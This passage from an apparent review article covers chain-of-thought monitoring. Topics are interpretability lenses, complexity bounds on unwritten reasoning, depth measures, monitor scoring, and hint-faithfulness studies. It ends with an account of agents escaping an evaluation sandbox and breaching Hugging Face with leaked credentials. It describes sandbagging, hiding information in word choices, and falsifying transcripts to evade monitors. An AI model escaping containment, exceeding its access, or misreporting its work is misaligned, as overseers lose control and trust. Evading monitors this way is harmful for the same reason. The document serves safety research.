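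Some readouts make no sense even to people who use the lens regularly, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. A monitor can't treat a position with such a readout as safe, because it may contain either noise or a concept that has no one-word name.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for human review, but are not comfortable saying that it is sufficient for monitoring or that every sophisticated plan must show up in the J-space. They worry about practised behaviour that bypasses the J-space, and about plans whose central idea takes several tokens to name. In his review, Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting why a model did something odd, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though he says hardly any existing interpretability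 method does better. He would like to use it to audit Google's Gemini models, and predicts it will be moderately useful there.

This fits the way developers already use internal evidence. In June 2026, a month before the J-lens paper, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 cited interpretability analyses as a sign that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses analyses of model internals as one check on whether the whole alignment assessment is reliable. In both cases the internal evidence supplements tests of behaviour.

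### Training through the J-space

If a model reasons silently with representations of words it might say, changing what it would say in a situation should also change how it reasons there, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random turn in each. They then asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. To produce good answers, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones. In one task, the model had silenced a failing test by making a function only return "False", and in its reflection it described this as deceptive. Finally, they trained Haiku to write the same reflections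 without seeing the principles. The training targeted only the reflections and never rewarded the model for doing the tasks differently.

They tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one, and the model had to write a progress report. The report scored 0 if the model admitted the fabrication and 1 if it presented the bug as real. Another 100 scenarios gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risks to earn higher fees. The response scored 0 if the model refused and told the user, and 1 if it followed the instruction.

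After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model began its answer. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the vectors for such words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second, to see whether the improvement depended on them.

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Fabricated bug | Deceptive role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
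| Original model, words deleted | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words deleted | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, the deletion removed most of the improvement and left the original model unaffected, so it doesn't make every model less honest. The result for deceptive roles is weaker. The trained model worsened from 0.05 to 0.23, but the original model also got worse, so the trained model's lead only shrank from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must have come from something other than those 63 words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest other contents of the J-space, or changes that the lens doesn't capture.

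The experiment supports the idea that speech and silent reasoning share a format. If they used separate representations, it would be unclear why training a model to talk about honesty changes what it does when nobody asks about it, and deleting the vectors for a set of words probably wouldn't undo the change. Nanda likes the technique but doesn't consider it much evidence for the theory, since other accounts of how language models work could also have suggested it. Training on thousands of thoughtful passages about honesty might make a model more honest even if the theory is wrong, and an honest model might well represent the word "honest" more strongly. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks would show how much the context matters.

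Once developers have trained a model this way, "honest" in its J-space is weaker evidence of good intentions, because they put the word there. Other training can also change the readings. In the pilot on political questions, fine-tuning the model to give compliant answers raised the signal to 130 per cent of its original level for relevant words and 115 per cent for unrelated ones, although nobody had trained the model against the lens. Developers would therefore need to recheck a monitor's thresholds after each round of training. Training a model against an internal monitor can make the signal useless, because the model may learn to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour.

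## Why long reasoning has to be written down

Nothing in a transformer's architecture makes a model use the J-space, so further training could move a computation out of it. Training is less able to eliminate written reasoning, because a calculation that never appears in the text can pass through the layers only once, and ordinary training doesn't add layers. When a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and start again from the first layer.

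If each step of a 400-step task takes one layer and depends on the step before, a model with 80 layers needs at least five forward passes (400 ÷ 80) to complete it. The first pass completes steps 1 to 80 and has to put the result into a token. The second pass reads that token and completes steps 81 to 160, and so on. The model therefore has to write at least four tokens between the first pass and the last.

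In practice the model would probably need more than four tokens. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, four tokens carry only 68 bits. If each intermediate result took ten tokens, the model would have to write 40.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks. They add that humans can, by default, understand what it writes there, and they call the combination the externalized reasoning property. The transformer architecture supports only the claim about working memory.

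### What complexity theory proves

The 400-step example assumes that each step must wait for the previous one to finish. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, study which problems actually require this. They model a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple gates with no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also how long the circuit would take if every gate ran as soon as its inputs were ready.

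AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible, so a TC⁰ circuit can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. No AC⁰ circuit can do this for strings of every length. Both classes lie inside P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

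*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about which problems transformers can solve. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it calculates with a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC⁰. The basic proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

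Writing removes this limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In the paper's construction, each forward pass looks up the two inputs to one gate, computes its output and writes it as the next token. The result is then available to later passes from their first layer, however deep in the circuit the gate was.

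*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a model can solve depends on how much it writes. The table combines its results with those of Li and colleagues for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still at most TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly more |
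| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds nothing because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. In the 400-step example, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of four tokens. A circuit large enough to check them all at once could pick out the consistent one using little more depth than a single pass. No real model is nearly that wide, but a limit on depth means little without a limit on size.

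These theorems have assumptions that matter when applying them to a real model. The advantage of writing is proven for a fixed number of bits, but for a growing number it depends on TC⁰ being smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open problem in August 2026. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, and a slightly generalised form of normalisation. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

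The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they imply that an 80-layer model must eventually fail at certain problems as inputs get longer, but they don't give the length at which this happens. Under the theorems, a model fails if it gets any input wrong, though a model that is right 95 per cent of the time could still do harm. And proving that a transformer could solve a problem doesn't show that training would produce the right weights.

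Li and colleagues trained small transformers to test the theory. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20 per cent, no better than guessing, even when training supplied the intermediate results as extra labels. With a chain of thought, the models learned the task well. On addition with remainders, which is easy to compute in parallel, shallow models trained with the extra labels could handle moderately long inputs without a chain of thought.

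### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because a layer in one architecture may do much more than a layer in another. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

To define it, they treat a whole run of the model as one large circuit, including the links from each output token to the next pass. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Some points in the circuit count as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens. For each interpretable point u, let f(u) be the function that computes it from the interpretable points before it. Then:

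opaque serial depth = max over u of [ min over circuits C computing f(u) of (longest path in C) ]

Using the minimum means that a roundabout implementation doesn't count as deep if a shallower circuit would give the same result. The circuits' size must be at most polynomial in the model's parameter count. Otherwise, a giant lookup table could replace almost any long calculation.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the algorithm calculates an upper bound on its depth from the network itself. It follows every path from one interpretable point to the next and adds up the depth of the operations along the longest path. A multiplication counts as 1. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, reducing eight numbers to four, then two, then one.

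Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one for a multiplication and one for an activation function. The second takes four, because each neuron also has to add four numbers, which takes two steps. The output takes three, one for a multiplication and two for addition, so the total is nine.

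They did the same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, by hand and with a program:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Counting by hand gives 170 to 190 steps per layer. Longer texts add very little. The bound for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 steps. The program does the count in seconds rather than hours, but it overestimates by about 28 per cent because it misses some simplifications.

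Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, and they infer that this design probably reduces depth. But this result isn't directly comparable with the one for Gemma 3 12B, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers instead of 48 and they measured it at 512 tokens instead of about 128,000. It's fair to conclude only that a model can gain parameters without gaining depth.

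They also worked out how depth grows in other architectures, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the activations and K the number of reasoning steps:

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer with written reasoning | L(log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | K × L(log T + log D) |
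| Text diffusion model | Depth of one pass |
| Model with a memory of stored activations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A text diffusion model produces a whole passage at once, then revises it repeatedly. Its depth is low only if the drafts count as interpretable. Even readable drafts may explain little. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

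The figure for recurrent layers is an upper bound, and for some designs it is far too high. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba and DeltaNet layers, which normally carry a state from token to token, have equivalent parallel forms with much less depth, so they count these designs as moderately deeper than a standard transformer.

### NLS depth

In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues published a version of the measure that relies less on judgment, called NLS depth (short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth). It is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a natural-language-rooted node, which is a point that meets their rule for interpretable bottlenecks, such as a token of ordinary written reasoning. The rule also forbids training the model by sending gradients back through the token, since that would shape the token like any other activation.

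Their gates are more powerful than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer of width d reading S tokens, they give the approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With both logarithms rounded up, an 80-layer model with a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have an NLS depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. For Gemma 3 1B, a detailed calculation gives at most 1,954, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490, because each gate computes more. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

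Notes and summaries in ordinary text leave NLS depth unchanged, even if a model relies on them for months or sends them to other agents. Memories stored as activations increase it, because the longest chain of such memories determines the depth. Suppose the 80-layer model saved a vector at the end of each of 50 sessions and used it to compute the next one. The longest path would be about 344,000 steps (50 × 6,880), with nothing readable along the way. The same rule applies to agents that exchange vectors. Sheffield and colleagues worry less about loops that take a day or a week per step than about fast ones, and they consider exempting the slow loops, but their main definition does not.

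None of the open text-reasoning models they examined has an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and they estimate it would double every three or four years at this rate. Storing or passing on vectors could increase it far more in a single step.

The measure is sometimes misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears unusually deep because each layer repeats a normalisation procedure many times, which adds about 12,200 steps. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't hide a plan. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition and suggest weighting paths by how much computation they contain.

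Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety organisation behind the NLS measure, sets out what developers should report. It would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. For these models, companies would publish:

- the rough distribution of opaque serial depth
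- whether agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of one another's caches
- evidence from tests of whether the models can reason or communicate without a monitor noticing
- a policy on trading monitorability for performance

Outside evaluators would verify the reports, possibly by interviewing employees instead of inspecting the architecture. The public currently gets much less information. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but GPT-4's architecture is secret.

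### Possible depth and learned depth

To show that a plan must appear in the text, an overseer would have to know that working it out takes more consecutive steps than the model can manage without writing. The algorithm gives a cautious limit on the steps the model can manage, but nobody can calculate the minimum number needed to plan something like a cyberattack. Even for simple mathematical problems, theorists mostly have conjectures. Gemma 3 27B's bound of 11,662 therefore can't serve as a threshold above which plans become visible.

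The bound also doesn't show that the model can do anything useful with 11,662 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are often much less efficient than the theoretical optimum. A model may have enough depth for a calculation but never have learned it. Training can also teach a model to do several steps it used to write down in a single forward pass, which makes it harder to monitor without changing its NLS depth.

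Sheffield and colleagues respond that depth should complement direct tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Test results depend on how hard researchers work to bring out an ability, and a model might deliberately do badly. Depth has neither problem, and a company can calculate it before deciding whether to train the model. That makes it better suited to comparing architectures than to certifying that a particular model is safe.

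### Shortcuts

A task can often be done in fewer sequential steps than its description suggests. Suppose someone rearranges five cards 400 times and asks for the final order. Following the rearrangements one by one takes 400 steps. But any two consecutive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, so a model could combine all the neighboring pairs at the same time, reducing 400 rearrangements to 200, then 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. If each of these nine rounds took eight layers, the whole computation would take 72 layers and fit into an 80-layer model with nothing written down.

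Li and colleagues' small transformers failed to learn this same kind of task without writing down intermediate steps, so the existence of a shortcut doesn't mean that training will find it. The number of rounds also still grows with the number of rearrangements, though very slowly. A task without such structure would give the model less opportunity to save depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one candidate, a standard form of planning under uncertainty that has no low-depth solution in general under widely believed conjectures. This suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

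Memorisation also reduces the depth a model needs, because a model that has seen a trick thousands of times can recall it instead of working it out again. Sheffield and colleagues reply that complexity theorists don't expect there to be a good general way to make up for missing depth with a modest increase in width. But that applies to problems in general, and a well-known hacking technique may be a special case that a model has memorised. Sheffield and colleagues also warn that a shallow model could learn skills from a deeper one's outputs that it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning.

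### How much reasoning harm requires

Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a company's systems. Sheffield and colleagues add the examples of starting an unauthorised deployment and performing well in training to gain power later. They argue that a model might consider many strategies in parallel but would eventually have to develop one and revise it.

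This argument is convincing for a complete plan carried out under observation. It doesn't cover simple cheating, or a dangerous action that a model can take in one step because people have already given it the necessary access. A model also may not have to keep the whole plan unwritten. If it could work out in a few unwritten steps how to falsify its transcript, it could do the rest of its reasoning in writing that the monitor never receives. Sheffield and colleagues note that models in the Hugging Face attack had a motive to tamper with their transcripts. The amount of unwritten reasoning that matters for safety may therefore be the amount needed to evade the monitor, which could be much less than the whole plan requires.

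### Written results may not be readable

The four tokens in the 400-step example have to carry results from one pass to the next, but the architecture doesn't require them to be numbers or words that a reader would recognise. The model could also hide the same information in ordinary prose. A choice between two equally suitable words, such as "big" and "large", can carry one bit. Sixty-eight such choices could carry as much as the four tokens, in a text that appeared to be about something else. The model would have to use some of its layers for encoding and decoding.

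Korbak and colleagues accept that models could give tokens meanings people can't decode, but reply that pretraining on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that this tendency currently dominates, but expect that enough fine-tuning could teach a transformer to hide its reasoning in text undetected.

Researchers can test for hidden content by rewording a model's reasoning while keeping its meaning, then checking whether the model still reaches the right answers. Rewording would remove a code based on the choice between "big" and "large". Sheffield and colleagues cite evidence that rewording can moderately reduce performance, though sometimes for innocent reasons, such as the loss of hedging words. In an experiment described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, training a base model on paraphrased reasoning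 worked about as well as training it on the original. Even if rewording did not reduce performance at all, the reasoning could still contain a code that rewording preserves, such as consistently using "good" to mean "bad".

Sheffield and colleagues considered making legibility part of NLS depth but decided against it, because developers would not know a model's depth before training it and would have an incentive to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. They also note that if a narrow channel lets a model pass on only a little information at a time, training may reward it for packing as much as possible into each token, which would favour a code over plain English. They are unsure whether that effect outweighs the arguments for a narrow channel.

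## What monitors learn from written reasoning

Long calculations force a transformer to write out intermediate steps, but the architecture doesn't determine how much a reader can learn from that text. The best-known argument for monitoring it is a July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, with 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations. They call chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but promising. They ask developers to test how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

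Their optimism depends partly on how companies train reasoning models. When someone asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, the steps are part of its reply, and training has pushed its replies to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before the reply, and reinforcement learning typically rewards only the final answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and, from a model misled by planted text, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

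### Necessity and propensity

Written reasoning can expose misbehaviour whether the model produces it because it has to (necessity) or only because it tends to (propensity). But necessity is a stronger basis for monitoring, because finding nothing wrong is then also informative.

Suppose an agent's written reasoning discusses only its assigned task. If breaking into a server takes more reasoning than the agent can do without writing, the text is evidence that it isn't planning a break-in. If the agent could plan a break-in within its activations, the text might look the same whether or not it was planning one. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety in such cases.

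Propensity is also easier to lose than necessity. A model might learn that someone reads its reasoning, or developers might penalise long reasoning and so train the model to skip important steps. Necessity weakens only as models become able to do more without writing, and opaque serial depth is meant to limit how much they can do that way. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

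*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model can't do something harmful, such as copying itself out of the company's servers, without writing out its reasoning. The developer then shows that a monitor would catch that reasoning. Any route to catastrophe that needs no written reasoning requires a separate argument.

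The first step is hard to test because a model whose reasoning section is blocked can do its working in the reply instead. A test can also underestimate the model, which might do better when it writes meaningless filler or might do badly on purpose. But if the tests allow for unwritten reasoning and the model still fails, the text can be an incomplete account of how the model thinks, and can include irrelevant or even inaccurate reasoning, as long as the dangerous reasoning appears too.

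### Scoring a monitor

Measuring monitorability requires cases where the experimenters already know what the monitor should find. OpenAI built a set of these for its 2025 monitorability paper. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets, along with scoring code. In some of the tests, a monitor has to predict an outcome or a process. In others, called intervention tests, it has to detect an influence that the experimenters create by changing something in the prompt.

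The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the real cases and clears 80 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention tests are the most complicated to score, because you can't tell from a single answer what caused it. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times without the change and 30 times with it. Suppose the change is a hint that the answer is B, and the model answers B in 6 of the 30 runs without the hint and 24 of the 30 with it. The hint raises the rate of B answers from 0.2 to 0.8, an effect of 0.6, so it accounts for about three quarters (0.6 ÷ 0.8) of the B answers in the hinted runs. The model would have given the remaining B answers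 anyway, so a monitor shouldn't be expected to find the hint's influence in those runs.

Even if a hint does nothing, about half of the problems will show a small rise in B answers by chance, and a monitor will then lose marks for failing to find an influence that never existed. To correct for this, Guan and colleagues now use 18 of each set of 30 runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible, and calculate the score from the other 12. In a test of sandbagging, monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run. After the correction, fewer than 10 per cent of the problems showed a credible effect from about step 600 onwards, which was too few to support any score, so the apparent drop was noise and not a sign that the model was learning to hide its reasoning.

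### Reading the text, the actions or both

A monitor's score also depends on what information it is given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares three monitors, according to excerpts in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. All three get the input. One also gets the chain of thought, another gets the model's outputs and tool calls with their results, and the third gets all of this. OpenAI uses the third kind to monitor Astra in practice.

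Written reasoning and actions help monitors detect different problems. A monitor that sees only actions can detect an agent deleting a database, whatever its reasoning contains. But *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that action-only monitors can't easily detect sandbagging or a model's awareness that it is being tested, although they work better on Astra than on earlier models.

Monitors that read only the text do worse on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to the LessWrong post, this is partly because Astra reasons in fewer tokens, which gives a monitor less evidence, but when it reasons for long enough, a monitor still has enough evidence. In some of the tests, monitorability stayed almost perfect. A fair comparison between models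 therefore has to account for length, as Guan and colleagues do by plotting their scores against the number of tokens in the chain of thought.

The drop also makes monitors' reports harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it may well be. But a monitor that depends partly on the chain of thought would also raise fewer flags if Astra behaved as badly as Sol but wrote less about it. The LessWrong post makes this objection to several of OpenAI's alignment results. Flags based on actions alone would be better evidence, since Astra's actions have not become harder to read.

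### Scores for legibility and coverage

Tests like OpenAI's need a lot of computing power and a specific misbehaviour to look for. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper check, in which a language model grades chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. They used difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, and graded only the correct answers, because a model that is lost may write confused reasoning for reasons unrelated to transparency. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, five models got these average scores, as percentages of the maximum:

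| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. The grader mostly took marks off for circular or convoluted writing, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. The results were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading, so the high scores don't come from one grader overrating its own writing.

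The numbers are less reassuring than they look, because both terms are defined more narrowly here than in the discussion of bottlenecks. Legibility means that the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning without help. Reasoning in Chinese about an English question can therefore score 0 even though a bilingual reader or another model would understand it, so the measure underestimates what a monitor could do in such cases.

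Coverage, by contrast, can overstate how much of the model's reasoning appears in the text, because the steps a human would need may not be the steps the model used. A diagnosis in Bürger and colleagues' study could get full marks for coverage even if the text never mentioned that the patient's sex had affected it. A score of 99 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 99 per cent of the relevant computation went through the text.

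The small losses of coverage may be more informative than the high averages. In some of GPT-OSS 120B's correct answers, the final solution was "never mentioned or supported by the reasoning". The model may have guessed, remembered the answer or worked it out in its activations. The grading rules give full marks to a chain of thought that admits to guessing at random on a multiple-choice question. Emmons and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by pretending to guess. They present the measure as a way to track a model's default behaviour, alongside tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

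### Tests with planted hints

The best-known evidence against trusting written reasoning comes from experiments on faithfulness, which is how accurately the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so experimenters introduce something to influence the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with C. The experimenters choose another option at random, say B, and ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep only the cases where the model switches to B. The hint probably caused the switch, so they count the reasoning as faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it doesn't.

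In Anthropic's 2025 version of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites these rates and reports higher ones, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, for newer open-weight models. Some of the difference may come from the grading. Claude Sonnet, used as the judge, classed 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful overall, while a combination of keyword matching and a smaller model classed 82.6 per cent as faithful. On hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Comparisons between studies with different graders are therefore unreliable.

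The same study compared the reasoning with the answers that users see:

| Model | Reasoning mentioned the hint | Answer mentioned the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures come from keyword matching, which can't distinguish a model that admits relying on a hint from one that merely repeats it, so they show the direction of the gap better than its size. Even so, someone who reads only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint, while someone who reads the reasoning usually would. This gap is a strong argument for monitoring the reasoning, even though the study concludes that reasoning models are systematically unfaithful.

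Models can leave out what influenced their answers even when no one has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found two problems in models' written reasoning on naturally worded prompts. In the first, a model with a consistent bias justifies its answer without mentioning the bias. For example, a model that leans towards "yes" might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when the question is reversed. In the second, a model solves a problem through a plainly illogical step and presents it as sound. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but still did it.

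### What a missing hint means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues against treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning can leave out the hint and still accurately describe the steps that led to the answer. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt a model to write out the case for B, and that written case might then determine the answer. A mention can also mislead, because a model may refer to the professor's opinion without being influenced by it.

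A monitor can check whether the argument for B is sound by reading only the argument. But to find out whether the model defers to authority, it needs to know about the professor, and an honest argument that leaves the professor out would give it the wrong impression.

Guan and colleagues argue for measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. They regard complete faithfulness as stricter than monitoring requires and hard or impossible to measure. In their example, if a model multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, its text is an incomplete record of the calculation, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. However, a monitor can't fill in an omitted motive the way it can fill in a fact it already knows.

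### Easy questions and hard tasks

Hint experiments mostly use questions that a model can answer without writing anything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used general-knowledge and school science questions, for example. The model can choose an answer within a forward pass, and the text that follows may justify a choice it has already made. Schulz, following earlier work at Google DeepMind, calls this "CoT-as-rationalization", as opposed to "CoT-as-computation", where the model needs the text to get the answer. Current models are worse at concealing reasoning that they need to write down.

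A model could fail to mention three quarters of the hints it uses on quiz questions and still reveal a long plan when it has to work one out in text. A low score on a hint test shows only that the model tends not to disclose what influenced it. The model may still need written reasoning for a difficult task. Korbak and colleagues similarly object that faithfulness tests typically use simple questions and don't distinguish a model's need to reason in text from its tendency to do so.

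Written reasoning can be unfaithful on hard questions as well as easy ones. The hidden bias that Bürger and colleagues found affected diagnoses that required written reasoning. Whether an influence can stay out of the written reasoning depends on how much reasoning the influence itself requires. Following a professor's hint takes very little, whether the question is about school science or an unfamiliar disease, while working out how to get through a series of unfamiliar security barriers takes much more.

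### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was that kind of task, and the agents wrote about it at length. OpenAI was running them without internet access on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They got out through flaws in a server that supplied software packages and looked for solutions to their test problems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes samples of the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and noted that this was "arguably unauthorized" but would still serve the goal. A monitor could have seen the problem just by reading the text.

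OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. The technical report that OpenAI published alongside the blog post explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents. The report adds that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The dates show how much difference this could have made:

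| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised package server offline |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 10 July | An agent shares 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
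| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face breach |

On this account, staff would have received the page by about 10 July, roughly nine days before the alert that started the investigation, and would have had time to prevent the breach.

But the claim is a reconstruction that OpenAI made after learning what to look for. To review past runs, the company used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is partly due to its having been adapted to it. A test on a different incident, with the monitor fixed in advance, would be much stronger evidence.

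The claim also doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed, because the monitoring system examines the agents' tool calls and sequences of activity as well as the reasoning. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a separate reviewer that judges risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The actions alone might therefore have been enough to trigger an alert. Running the monitor on the same transcripts without the reasoning would show how much the reasoning added.

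False alarms are another problem. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, argues that finding the relevant reasoning among millions of runs was a bigger practical difficulty than concealment. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, a million runs would produce a thousand false alarms. Some would come from agents behaving well, since agents that refused to join the hacking also wrote about it, including one that called it "clearly unethical". cep also notes that the first useful leads came from infrastructure data, not from the reasoning.

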